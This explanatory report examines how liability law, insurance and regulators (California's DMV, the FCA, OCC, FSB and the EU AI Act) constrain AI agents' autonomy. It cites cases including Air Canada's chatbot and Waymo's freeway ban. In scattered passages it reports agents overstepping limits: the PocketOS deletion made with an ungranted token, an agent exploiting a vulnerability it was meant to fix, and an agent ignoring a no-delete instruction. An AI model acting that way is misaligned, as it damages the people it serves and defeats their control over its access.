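The best-known ruling concerns a refund of a few hundred dollars. On November 11, 2022, the day their grandmother died, Jake Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked its chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travelers. The chatbot replied that passengers who had already traveled could still claim the lower fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply linked to a page with the airline's actual policy, which didn't allow claims after travel. Moffatt paid full price in both directions, applied for the refund on November 17 and spent that winter emailing the airline about it.

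British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, decided the case in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site.

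To win, Moffatt had to prove negligent misrepresentation, not just that the chatbot was wrong. This claim has five elements: the airline owed Moffatt a duty of care, its statement was untrue or misleading, it made the statement negligently, Moffatt reasonably relied on it, and this caused a loss. Rivers found all five. He found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that Moffatt had no reason to trust one part of the website over another. He ordered the airline to pay C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

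The ruling has limited authority because, as Business Law Today notes, it is not a court decision. The chatbot also only gave information, so it was not an AI agent in the sense of a system that takes actions. But it would be odd to hold a company responsible for what its software tells customers and not for what the software does with their money.

The actuary Li explains in *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents* that no jurisdiction treats AI agents as legal persons, so the law attributes their actions to their owners. Li cites the law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, who argue that because AI agents have no intentions, responsibility falls on the people or companies they act for.

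A larger case, *Mobley v. Workday*, may extend liability to the companies that supply AI systems. The plaintiff alleges that Workday's software, which employers use to screen job applicants, discriminates. In July 2024 a federal court in California let the case proceed on the theory that Workday could be directly liable as the employers' agent, in the older legal sense of someone who acts on another's behalf. In May 2025 the court allowed a nationwide collective action. Neither ruling decided whether anyone had discriminated.

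The Ninth Circuit's August 2026 decision on Perplexity's shopping assistant involved an AI agent, but it concerned access to Amazon's computers, not liability for an agent's mistakes. There is still little case law on how careful a company must be when it lets an agent act alone.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a proposal by Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) for insuring AI agents, describes how American courts generally judge negligence. They weigh the cost of a further precaution against the harm it would be expected to prevent. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance each year of causing a $20 million loss, and having a person approve its riskiest actions would cut the chance to 0.4%. The approvals would prevent $120,000 of expected loss a year. If they cost $50,000 a year, a company that skipped them would probably be negligent. In practice, nobody knows these probabilities in advance,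 and a court has to estimate them after the accident.

### What a judgment can change

Moffatt waited 15 months from the first booking to the decision, and by then the ruling could do little about the chatbot. A year earlier, an Air Canada employee had admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and told Moffatt that the airline had noted the issue so that it could update the chatbot. The tribunal ordered only a payment, so if the airline did update the chatbot, it was responding to a complaint rather than the ruling.

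Courts also act only when someone brings a claim, and most people will not sue over a few hundred dollars. Suppose a chatbot's mistake costs 1,000 passengers $650 each, and ten of them sue and win. The company pays $6,500 for $650,000 of harm. A $50,000 precaution that would have prevented all of the harm would have saved the company only $6,500. Collective actions such as the one against Workday reduce this problem by combining many claims, but only if the victims know what happened to them, and a rejected job applicant may never learn that software made the decision.

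Claimants may also struggle to prove what an agent did. Li points out that agents often leave thin records and may behave differently when given the same task twice. But missing evidence can hurt the company too. When Air Canada produced no evidence of what its bereavement fare would have been, Rivers accepted Moffatt's figure.

Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) cites a study by the insurance broker Gallagher, which found that AI-related lawsuits rose 137% from 2024 to 2025. According to Carrier Management, the data came from Testudo. Testudo underwrites AI risks, so it benefits if companies worry about being sued. Most of the lawsuits have been about issues such as intellectual property, privacy, discrimination and statements to shareholders, so they give little indication of how courts will treat an agent that deletes a customer's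 database.

Courts can sometimes stop an agent directly, as the district judge tried to do with Perplexity's assistant, but they probably have more influence on companies that weren't part of the case. Trout and colleagues observe that one ruling can change the standard of care for a whole class of companies overnight. But a ruling affects how those companies behave only if they hear of it and expect someone to sue them. In Europe, the Commission has withdrawn its proposed AI Liability Directive, which Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* describes as an attempt to give people harmed by AI the same protection as people harmed by other technologies.

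### What are insurers excluding?

An insurer worried about agents can exclude their mistakes from a policy, cap what it will pay, charge more, or require safeguards. Until recently, most insurers did none of these things. Their policies did not mention AI, so they covered many of its mistakes by default. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) says coverage lawyers call this "silent AI". Trout and colleagues report that over 90% of insurers' exposure to agent risk was still silent in March 2026. Silent cover does not restrain a company, because the insurer pays for the agent's mistakes without having asked what the agent may do.

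In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which drafts the standard forms behind most American general liability policies, introduced three optional policy amendments, called endorsements, that each exclude certain harms "arising out of" generative AI.

| Form | Cover it amends | Harms it excludes |
|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Commercial general liability | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury |
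| CG 40 48 | Commercial general liability | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Products and completed operations | Bodily injury and property damage |

Personal and advertising injury includes harms such as defamation. All three forms are optional, so an exclusion applies only if the insurer adds it.

The forms define generative AI as a machine-based learning system or model, trained on data, that can create content or responses. Trout and colleagues point out that this groups systems that only return content with agents that plan and act. An agent built on a language model would therefore normally fall under the definition. But the forms can only remove cover that a general liability policy provided. An agent that sends a payment to the wrong account injures nobody and damages no property, so the new exclusions would probably not affect that loss. The exclusions matter more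 for an agent that runs machinery.

W. R. Berkley's "absolute" exclusion applies to more kinds of AI and more kinds of claims. The insurer wrote it for directors and officers, errors and omissions, and fiduciary liability policies. *"A-Eye" on Coverage*, from Jones Day, quotes its definition of AI, which includes any machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate "predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions". An old-fashioned credit-scoring model could qualify. Insurance Journal reports that the exclusion also applies to the insured company's policies and procedures on AI. Directors accused of supervising an agent badly might therefore have no cover under a policy with this exclusion, which gives them a personal reason to ask what the agent is allowed to do.

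It is much harder to find out how many policies contain these exclusions. PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*, citing The Information, reported that Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers had asked state regulators to let them exclude AI-related damage from general liability policies, and that regulators had approved more than 80% of the requests. Approval allows an insurer to use an exclusion but does not show that it has. Joe Lam, who helped write the ISO forms, told Insurance Journal in July that he did not know how many insurers were adopting them. In September, *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) reported that the market was split, with no clear standard, and that most insurers were still silent about AI.

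Cyber insurance, which is more relevant to a deleted database, has changed less. Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026) found that cyber insurers were mostly clarifying how their existing wording applies to AI, not adding exclusions, though some were discussing targeted ones. Competition may also slow the spread of exclusions. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who handles insurance disputes, told Insurance Journal that aggressive exclusions could make an insurer's policies less attractive. Jones Day advises companies to negotiate to remove or narrow exclusions, and notes that courts read them narrowly. No leading case has tested the new AI exclusions yet.

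An exclusion cannot make a company more careful if the company doesn't know about it. Erin Kenneally argues in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (Hinton, 2026) that most companies that have lost cover for AI are unaware of it. Her company aims to supply insurers with evidence for pricing AI risk, so she has a commercial interest in saying this, but the wording of policies makes it plausible. *The End of ‘Silent AI’?*, a guide for policyholders by the law firm Fenwick, warns that an insurer can narrow cover by revising definitions, without adding anything labeled an AI exclusion, and that the company may discover this only when it makes a claim.

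### Insurance written for agents

Some insurers now sell cover specifically for AI. According to PYMNTS, they include Munich Re and several startups, such as Armilla and Corgi, and the limits on their standalone policies run from $2 million up to $50 million. A year's cover can cost as little as a few hundred dollars or as much as several hundred thousand. Trout and colleagues consider even the highest limits one or two orders of magnitude too low for the largest deployments, and describe the policies as expensive and often narrow.

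These policies could restrain agents more directly than exclusions do, because an insurer that knowingly covers an agent has a reason to ask about it. Trout and colleagues recommend asking whether the agent carries out actions or only recommends them, how much human oversight it has, what it can access, and how often reviewers overrule it. Most of these questions are about how much the agent may do on its own, so if the answers affect the premium, a company pays more for giving its agent more freedom.

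They also suggest asking whether the staff in charge know the "rule of two". Under this rule, an agent should be able to do at most two of the following:

- process input from untrusted sources,
- access private data, or
- communicate with outsiders or make significant internal changes.

Someone who controls the input of an agent with all three powers could trick it into leaking or altering data. An agent that reads incoming mail, searches a private inbox and sends replies breaks the rule, although many people want an email agent to do all three.

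Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which maintains AIUC-1, a certification standard for agents. To be certified, an agent must meet set benchmarks in tests that the company repeats every quarter. Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026) reports that the startup Harbor wants to go further by monitoring every agent a company runs, blocking bad actions before they happen and insuring the remaining risk. An insurer that did this would itself make some of the decisions about agents' individual actions.

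Such requirements are not yet standard. *How AI liability risks are challenging the insurance landscape* reports that Panos Leledakis, who runs an academy for the insurance industry, said insurers were starting to look for human review of client messages written with AI's help. He could not confirm that insurers generally use a company's AI governance to decide whether to cover it. Requiring human review may also achieve little if the reviewers approve dangerous actions, as most of the testers in Anthropic's experiment did. An insurer could check for this by asking how often reviewers overrule the agent.

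Accidents without an attacker fit awkwardly into older policies, because most cyber policies are designed for a security event such as a break-in. Claims Journal gives the example of a company that gives an agent permission to enter its network and fix vulnerabilities. The agent then exploits one and exposes sensitive data, with no hacker involved. The PocketOS deletion had no attacker either, though the agent used a token that nobody had given it.

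Insurers also worry that many agents could fail at once. Trout and colleagues report that three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of business deployments. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, each with a 1% yearly chance of a $20 million loss. If the losses are independent, the insurer should expect about ten a year, costing $200 million, and would very rarely see more than 20. If all the companies use the same model and a flaw in it would hit them all together, the expected yearly cost is the same, but the insurer has a 1% chance each year of losing $20 billion.

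An insurer may refuse to cover a reliable agent because it already covers too many similar ones. The refusal reflects the insurer's caution about its own finances and is only weak evidence that the agent is unfit for the job.

### When would a lack of insurance stop a deployment?

Suppose an agent saves a company $400,000 a year but has a 1% chance each year of causing a $20 million loss for which the company would be liable. If the company can pay for such a loss, its expected liability is $200,000 a year. It comes out $200,000 ahead on average, so it uses the agent.

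A company with only $5 million in assets can't lose more than $5 million. Its expected loss is therefore only $50,000 a year, which leaves an expected net gain of $350,000, so it uses the agent even more readily. Victims bear the other $150,000 of expected loss. Economists call such a company "judgment-proof" because it can't pay the full judgment against it.

If an insurer excludes the agent from both companies' policies, both can still use it. On these numbers, the exclusion restrains the smaller company less, even though that company's victims would receive less compensation. The calculation leaves out the owners' attachment to their business, which might make them more cautious about a 1% chance of ruin.

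The difference matters more when the agent is less useful. If it saved only $100,000 a year, the company that can pay would give it up, while the smaller company would still expect to gain $50,000. Including the victims' losses, the agent would cost $100,000 a year more than it saved. This is over-delegation, and excluding the agent from the smaller company's insurance would not prevent it.

A customer or lender can prevent this by refusing to deal with a company that lacks $20 million of cover. If no insurer will sell the cover, both companies have to stop. If an insurer offers it for $300,000, both can still profit from the agent that saves $400,000, but would lose money on the one that saves $100,000. The smaller company's lack of assets no longer gives it an advantage, because the premium reflects the whole $20 million.

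The same demand can also block a useful agent. If the insurer is very uncertain and charges $450,000, both companies will give up an agent that saves $400,000, although its expected harm is only $200,000.

People already need insurance to do many things in other industries. *Encouraging Insurers to Regulate* (Logue, 2015) notes that most people cannot buy a home without a mortgage, or get a mortgage without homeowners insurance. Most American states require drivers to carry liability insurance, and it is hard to practice medicine or law without professional cover. *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) reports that after the attacks of September 11, 2001, insurers limited or stopped covering terrorism, and major construction projects halted because bank loans often required such insurance.

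It is unclear how often customers or lenders demand comparable cover for AI agents. Large companies may also be able to meet the demand without an outside insurer. Trout notes that Google and Microsoft already insure themselves through captives, subsidiaries that insure their parent companies. Fenwick suggests that policyholders use captives to cover AI risks that commercial insurers exclude. A captive can compensate victims, but it is not independent enough to restrain its owner.

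### Can insurers act as private regulators?

In their influential 2012 paper *Outsourcing Regulation*, law professors Ben-Shahar and Logue argued that insurers have the information and the motive to regulate safety, and can sometimes do it better than governments. In a condensed version for the Cato Institute, they explain that once a customer has paid the premium, the insurer keeps whatever it saves by preventing an accident. An insurer that finds a cheap precaution can also lower its prices and attract customers.

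One of their examples is LoJack, a hidden transmitter that helps the police find stolen cars. Thieves cannot tell which cars have one, so each transmitter also protects other people's cars. Drivers therefore buy too few of them. Insurers, who cover many of those other cars, often offer a 20% discount to drivers who install it. Drivers can still choose, and will install LoJack if it costs less than the discount saves them. An insurer could similarly offer a discount to companies that give their agents read-only access.

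The main objection is moral hazard, the tendency of insured people to take less care because somebody else will pay. Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz argued in 2022 that insurers seldom do more than limit this problem, which insurance itself creates. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout 2025) lists other failures that critics cite, including underpricing risk to win customers and encouraging policyholders to hide information or tick boxes to avoid liability. An insurer improves safety overall only if it makes its customers more careful than they would be without insurance.

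The $20 million example shows how both sides could be right. Suppose, as before, that requiring human approval of the agent's riskiest actions costs $50,000 a year and cuts the chance of the loss from 1% to 0.4%. Suppose also that an insurer that accounts for the approvals would lower its premium from $300,000 to $120,000.

| Company | What it saves a year by adding approvals | Worth $50,000? |
|---|---|---|
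| Uninsured, can pay $20 million | $120,000 | Yes |
| Uninsured, has $5 million | $30,000 | No |
| Insured, premium reflects the approvals | $180,000 | Yes |
| Insured, premium ignores the approvals | $0 | No |

If the premium ignores approvals, the first company becomes less careful once insured, because it stops paying for a precaution it would have adopted on its own. If the premium reflects approvals, insurance makes the $5 million company more careful. This fits Trout's argument that insurance can reduce harm where companies would otherwise take too little care, for example because they could not pay for the damage. He expects less benefit for small risks and faulty products, where customers already punish careless companies.

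Which row of the table describes AI insurance depends on whether insurers can tell a carefully run agent from a carelessly run one. In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) doubt that they can, based on the record of cyber insurance. Cyber insurers assessed companies with long questionnaires that missed technical details, and avoided more intrusive checks for fear of losing customers. They set most premiums by a company's revenue or industry, so a company that improved its security often paid no less. When ransomware claims surged unexpectedly in 2019 and 2020, insurers doubled or tripled many premiums. Schwarcz and Wolff expect agents to be even harder to assess, because companies rarely have to report agents' mistakes and experts don't agree on which safeguards work.

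They also warn that an insurer can reduce its costs without preventing any harm. Some cyber insurers bring in lawyers early to keep an investigation's findings out of later lawsuits. This can lower the payout, but the insurer then learns less about which precautions failed.

Trout replies that data are easier to obtain for AI systems than for many earlier technologies. An insurer can attack an agent in a test and see what it does, which nobody can safely do with a nuclear reactor. He adds that cyber insurers have begun to scan their customers' systems continuously and have agreed to require controls such as multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides a password). Even a crude premium that rises with the scale of a deployment could discourage companies from using risky agents too widely, but it would not reward them for making each agent safer, which is the failure that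 Schwarcz and Wolff describe.

Trout also cites historical evidence. After American states made employers liable for injuries at work in the 1910s, insurers sent inspectors and safety engineers into factories, and injury rates fell by half between 1926 and 1945. Technology improved over the same period, so it is uncertain how much of the decline was due to insurers. Nuclear insurers estimated one serious incident per 400 years of reactor operation, which proved much closer to the actual rate than the government's estimate of one per 20,000 years. This shows that insurers can price a rare risk with little data, but not that their pricing made reactors safer.

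Insurance may be better at limiting what agents can access than at improving how they behave. Insurers can check fairly easily whether an agent can delete a company's backups, but it is much harder to predict whether the agent will obey an instruction not to delete them.

Insurers may not yet be asking customers the right questions about AI risk. Trout and colleagues cite one survey in which nearly half of underwriters at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, thought their customers managed AI risk adequately, and another in which only one in five businesses said they had a mature model for governing autonomous agents. The surveys differed in their respondents and questions, but the contrast suggests that some underwriters are too trusting.

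### Has a lack of cover stopped anyone?

There is little sign so far that companies have canceled or restricted agents because they could not insure them. Trout and colleagues argue that missing insurance will hold back the use of AI, so they have good reason to look for such cases, but they rely on surveys and an economic estimate instead. In one survey, about 60% of business leaders said they had intentionally slowed their use of AI, but they cited concern about errors and malfunctions. In another, more than 90% wanted insurance designed for generative AI. A company that wants insurance may still use an agent while it shops for cover.

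Trout's employer also estimates that about $200 billion of potential US economic output over ten years depends on insurers. It got this figure by changing one input to an International Monetary Fund forecast, without access to the full model. The estimate is therefore based on the assumption that a weak insurance market would slow adoption, and is not evidence that this has happened.

Insurers' reluctance has not stopped the developers themselves. Trout wrote in January 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic could not buy enough insurance because insurers were balking at the multibillion-dollar lawsuits against them. Both companies have kept releasing more capable agents since then. They have far more money than most companies that deploy agents, and their investors accept large risks, so a small hospital that could not get enough insurance might behave differently. But their example shows that a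 company can keep operating without adequate cover if nobody it depends on requires it.

The next policy renewals may offer better evidence, as McMullin expects them to make the use of the new exclusions clearer. Researchers could then compare companies whose insurers excluded AI with similar companies whose insurers did not, and see whether those that lost cover withdrew their agents, added approval steps or carried on as before.

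## How do regulators limit what agents may do?

A regulator can restrict an AI system before it has hurt anyone, which courts and insurers seldom do. On November 11, 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred driverless cars run by Waymo, a company owned by Google's parent, from every freeway in the state. According to Waymo, the construction-zone incidents that led to the order caused no collisions or injuries. Waymo and its passengers were willing to use the freeways, so the restriction came entirely from the DMV.

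A driverless car fits the definition of an AI agent, since it takes actions toward a destination that someone has given it. Regulators have much more experience with these cars than with software agents, which they mostly limit in other ways. They have three main instruments:

- A permit. Nobody may carry out the activity until the regulator allows it, and the regulator can later narrow or withdraw its permission.
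- Supervision. A licensed firm chooses its own tools, but the regulator holds it responsible for whatever they do.
- A general duty. Everyone who makes or uses a certain kind of system must meet the same standard, whatever their industry.

### Waymo's permit

California's binding rules for driverless cars set levels of autonomy directly. A company must first test its cars with a driver in the vehicle, then without one, before offering them to the public. Inside Global Tech, a law firm's blog, reports that a light vehicle must cover at least 100,000 test miles, and a heavy one at least 1,000,000, before commercial driverless use.

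Within each stage, the company proposes most of the details. California DMV regulations require the company to identify the roads, weather and other conditions in which its cars cannot drive reliably, and to explain how the cars will react if they encounter those conditions. The company also certifies that it has tested the cars and is satisfied that they are safe. To change the terms of a deployment permit, it must describe its "safety case" (a structured argument that the system is safe) and the supporting evidence.

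The California DMV does not say what would make a safety case good enough. Its *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that no single safety standard exists for automated driving, so the department asks companies to state which standards and methods they used. It also asks them to describe how the evidence supports the safety case, rather than submit all of the evidence, which may be highly technical and very long.

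The rules also give some power to people outside the department. If an emergency official sends an electronic message marking an area to avoid, the company must direct its fleet to leave or avoid that area within two minutes. Few software agents are subject to similar outside control.

The freeway order followed two incidents. On November 5, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on U.S. Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco, according to the Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). The next day, another Waymo tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. An officer swerved in front of the car to slow it down, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

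KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that the California DMV had already imposed restrictions after similar incidents on May 18. In June, Waymo recalled thousands of cars to install software that would keep them out of construction zones. Federal regulators had counted 13 cases of cars entering these zones in Phoenix and San Francisco in April and May, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Halts Freeway Rides After Crackdown by California DMV* (2026). When it happened again in November, the DMV found that Waymo's driverless freeway operations posed "an imminent hazard to public safety".

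*DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) reports that the order changed both of Waymo's driverless permits, one for deployment and one for testing. Waymo told Potter that it was still testing on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel. The department had in effect sent the company back to the first stage on freeways. Waymo also suspended freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where California has no authority.

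### Average safety and one repeated failure

The department issued the order because of a particular failure that had continued after Waymo tried to fix it. Waymo says its cars have 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, which would have been a strong argument against the order if the department had based it on average reliability. The department will lift the order when Waymo shows that it has corrected the failure. Potter reports that the department wants proof that the cars can reliably detect construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards.

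A system can perform well on average and still have a serious weakness in an unusual situation. The numbers below are invented and assume that both groups drive the same distance in the same mix of conditions.

| Injury crashes | Human drivers | Driverless cars |
|---|---|---|
| In closed construction zones | 1 | 10 |
| Everywhere else | 99 | 8 |
| Total | 100 | 18 |

Driverless cars could have 82% fewer injury crashes overall and still be ten times as dangerous in construction zones. Waymo's record there may be much better than that, since it reports no collisions in the freeway incidents. But its overall figure cannot show that the cars are safe around road workers, who are on foot and did not choose to have a driverless car near them.

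The order may still make some passengers less safe. It covers all freeway driving, including the great majority of miles with no construction, and some passengers will now travel with human drivers instead. If Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers on ordinary stretches of freeway, some of those passengers will be hurt in crashes that a Waymo would have avoided. The 82% figure does not show whether the cars are safer there either, because it combines freeways with city streets.

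The department barred Waymo's cars from the whole setting in which the failure occurred, rather than only from construction zones, because a car that doesn't recognize a closure cannot reliably obey a rule about closures. Waymo had also already tried to keep its cars out of construction zones with an earlier fix. The restriction resembles giving a coding agent read-only access after it has ignored an instruction not to delete anything.

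### Supervision of banks and other financial firms

Most financial regulators do not issue permits for individual agents. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates British financial firms, published *Our approach to Agentic AI* on November 24, 2026. The paper sets out expectations for financial firms, technology providers and social media platforms.

Responsibility stays with the regulated firm and its senior managers, even if another company built the agent. Albu (2026) reports in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* that a firm must be able to show that it understands how much autonomy its systems have, what risks they create, and which controls it needs in real time and under stress. The firm must also justify an agent's autonomy, but these expectations set no fixed limit on it.

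A lender might let an agent arrange loans of up to £5,000 without human approval. The FCA does not set that limit and could not easily object to it in the abstract. But if the agent starts arranging loans that customers cannot repay, the lender cannot pass the blame to the agent's developer. A senior manager will have to explain why the firm thought £5,000 was safe and why nobody noticed the problem sooner. The FCA can ask for this explanation without waiting for a borrower to sue.

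The statement is guidance, but some of the duties it describes are binding. Under the Consumer Duty, an existing set of rules, firms must avoid causing foreseeable harm to customers. Firms must also get authorization before carrying out regulated activities such as payment services or credit broking. Albu notes that Parliament decides which activities need authorization, and that the FCA can intervene against companies that offer them without it.

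The FCA also wants firms to prepare for their customers' agents. Firms should work out how to tell when they are dealing with an agent, what the customer has consented to and what the agent is allowed to do. The FCA asks them to consider whether to accept payment instructions from agents, and what liabilities they would take on if they did. It therefore leaves firms to decide whether to allow agents, as American banks did when they began blocking them.

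In late November, the FCA outlined good and poor practice and said that agents need clear limits to protect consumers, O'Hanlon (2026) reports in *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI*. The FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026) collects such examples from the regulator's work with firms. These examples are not rules, but a firm that copies one of poor practice will find it harder to argue that the resulting harm was unforeseeable.

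The American guidance is even less binding. On November 4 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued a framework to help its examiners evaluate banks' use of AI. The framework calls AI "super intelligence", a term that Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) traces to a recent executive order.

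According to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026), the framework contains no enforceable standards, and the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it. Under the framework, a bank may classify an AI system's risk by its possible consequences, the "transfer of agency" and the degree of human oversight instead of by its technical sophistication. A simple agent that moves money on its own could therefore rank as riskier than a much more capable model that only drafts letters.

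The OCC's (2026) framework describes two kinds of human control. With a human in the loop, a person normally approves an action before it happens. With a human on the loop, the agent acts while a person watches and can intervene. The framework does not specify which kind a bank should choose, but an examiner who has read it may ask the bank to explain its choice, so the bank has a reason to prepare an answer. The OCC also provides a way to sort agents into risk tiers, which it labels as illustrative.

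The Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body that sets standards for financial regulation, goes a little further. Its final guidance of October 15 recommends that firms set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek human approval, according to Reuters' *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026). A trigger might be a payment above a certain amount or to a new recipient. The firm would still choose the amount, and the FSB cannot require it to have a trigger. National regulators have to turn such recommendations into rules or supervisory practice.

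The FSB also dropped its June draft's guideline that firms should treat AI as "synthetic employees". The final version warns that agents do not reason like humans and may interpret goals in unexpected ways. The change matters because a manager who thinks of an agent as an employee may give it an employee's access and expect it to understand unwritten rules.

In Hong Kong, the industry welcomed a November paper from the Hong Kong Monetary Authority, which supervises the territory's banks. Lai (2026), in *Hong Kong regulatory approach seen as supportive for agentic AI*, adds that smaller banks could struggle with model governance, which means testing, documenting and monitoring the models they use. If so, supervision may limit equally reliable agents more at small banks than at large ones, which can afford the staff to justify giving an agent more freedom.

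### A general duty of human oversight

The European Union's AI Act applies across industries. Article 14 requires the makers of "high-risk" AI systems to design them so that people can effectively oversee them during use. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine recommends.

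Article 14 requires oversight proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and context of use, but it does not generally require a person to approve each action. A company could argue that an agent acting alone complies if a trained employee monitors it and can press a stop button, although nobody at PocketOS could have pressed one in time.

The Act is much more specific about systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces. Nobody may act on an identification until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, with some exceptions for policing, migration and border control. For this one use, the Act sets a maximum level of autonomy, which applies however accurate the system is.

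None of these duties applies yet. Article 14 was due to take effect in August 2026 for a list of sensitive uses, including hiring, credit scoring and the safety of power and water supplies. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed this to December 2, 2027. For AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices, the new date is August 2, 2028. Companies designing systems for those years have a reason to prepare now, but a company that gives a hiring agent too much freedom today does not breach Article 14.

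### Which texts are binding?

| Text | Legal force | Who chooses how much an agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| California's driverless vehicle rules | Binding | The company proposes, and the regulator approves or restricts |
| FCA statement | Guidance on duties that are partly binding | The firm, which must justify its choice |
| OCC framework | Guide for examiners, with no enforceable standards | The bank |
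| FSB guidance | International recommendation | The firm, using triggers for human approval |
| Article 14 of the EU AI Act | Binding law that does not yet apply | The maker and user, except for biometric identification |

Only California's rules and the EU's provision on biometric identification set a level of autonomy. Under the other texts, companies choose the level themselves and are expected to consider that choice and, in some cases, justify it. This approach is sensible when the same agent may be safe for one task and dangerous for another, and when its reliability may change with the next model. A single £5,000 limit for every lending agent would probably be too high for some firms and too low for others.

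But it also means that the limit is only as strict as the firm's own judgment, unless the regulator can challenge that judgment. A firm that overestimates its agent can write a sincere and detailed justification for giving it too much freedom.

### When regulators allow more

Regulators can also expand what agents may do. On November 21, 2025, the California DMV expanded the area where Waymo could operate. CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis* reports that the company's cars had previously driven only on the San Francisco Peninsula, in San Jose and in Los Angeles, mainly within the city limits. Waymo still needed approval from the California Public Utilities Commission to carry passengers in San Diego. Less than a year later, the DMV barred Waymo's cars from the freeways.

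The department's 2026 rules also removed a ban on autonomous vehicles weighing 10,001 pounds or more, according to TTNews' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks*. To qualify, companies must complete the test miles and describe a safety case.

The truck drivers' union opposes this. In August 2026, the Teamsters (2026) publicized a lawsuit over the rules and cited a poll in which four in five California voters supported requiring a human safety operator in every self-driving truck and delivery vehicle. Xavier Becerra, then a candidate for governor, had promised to reverse the rules on heavy vehicles if elected. The union has its members' jobs to protect, and a poll's wording can affect its result.

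Waymo can return to the freeways under the freeway order by showing that its cars have improved. A permanent requirement for a human operator in trucks would apply however much the trucks improved, which would make it an institutional version of the willingness brake.

In January 2026, Utah announced a pilot in which an AI system from Doctronic could renew prescriptions without a doctor's approval. Utah's AI policy office can temporarily relax state rules for a company that accepts conditions. The pilot covered renewals of about 190 common drugs and excluded controlled substances. Doctors were to review the first 250 renewals in each class of medication before the system could handle that class alone.

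Of these arrangements, Utah's plan links autonomy to reliability most explicitly, because the agent gains freedom one class of drugs at a time. But even if the doctors found no serious errors in 250 renewals, the true rate of such errors could plausibly be as high as 1.2%. To be equally confident that the rate was below 0.1%, they would have to review about 3,000 renewals without finding one. Whether 1.2% would be acceptable depends on how harmful the errors are and how often doctors make the same ones.

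The pilot also shows that institutions can enable delegation as well as restrict it. Prescribing requires a license, so a patient in Utah could not have authorized an AI system to renew a prescription, however willing they were, until the state removed that limit.

### Do the rules bind in practice?

California has used its powers. The freeway order came six days after the first of the two November incidents. Another company, Cruise, lost both its deployment permit and its driverless testing permit, according to a California Assembly paper. Losing a permit or access to the freeways matters more to a company than an ordinary fine. Police can now issue citations to driverless car companies, but Phil Koopman, a specialist in self-driving car safety, said in ABC7 News's *Driverless cars can now get citations* that a ticket for several hundred dollars "doesn't mean much to a big company".

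The same case shows the weakness of relying on a company's corrections. After May, the department and Waymo both took measures to prevent construction-zone incidents, and Waymo resumed freeway rides later in the year. The department learned that the measures had failed when cars drove into another closure. Although the permit had not prevented the failure, it let the department act quickly once the failure was visible.

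Failures by software agents are often harder to see than a car's. Anyone can film a car that tries to pass the police, and a video of the incident spread widely before the order became public. If a bank's agent gives bad advice to a few hundred customers, the regulator may have to rely on the bank to notice and report it. The FCA and OCC documents are only weeks old, so there has been little time to see whether either regulator will penalize a firm for giving an agent too much autonomy.

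Checking a company's reasoning takes skilled staff. California charges $3,275 to process an application for a deployment permit or a change to one, which would pay for perhaps a few days of an engineer's time. The department may have other money for reviews, and its rules allow it to consult outside experts. But a company can spend years on its safety case, so the reviewer will usually know less about the system than the applicant. The California Assembly paper counts 36 companies permitted to test with a driver and six permitted to test without one. A supervisor reviewing every agent at every bank would face a much larger task.

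Gaps in scope may matter more than weak enforcement. The OCC supervises national banks, not the software companies whose agents log in to customers' accounts. Article 14 will cover only high-risk systems, so it would not apply to an agent that tidies an inbox or maintains reservation software. None of the five texts in the table would help the drivers left without rental cars after the PocketOS deletion. The European Commission has separate powers over the developers of general-purpose models and reportedly plans to investigate two of them, but those powers do not govern how a small company configures an agent.

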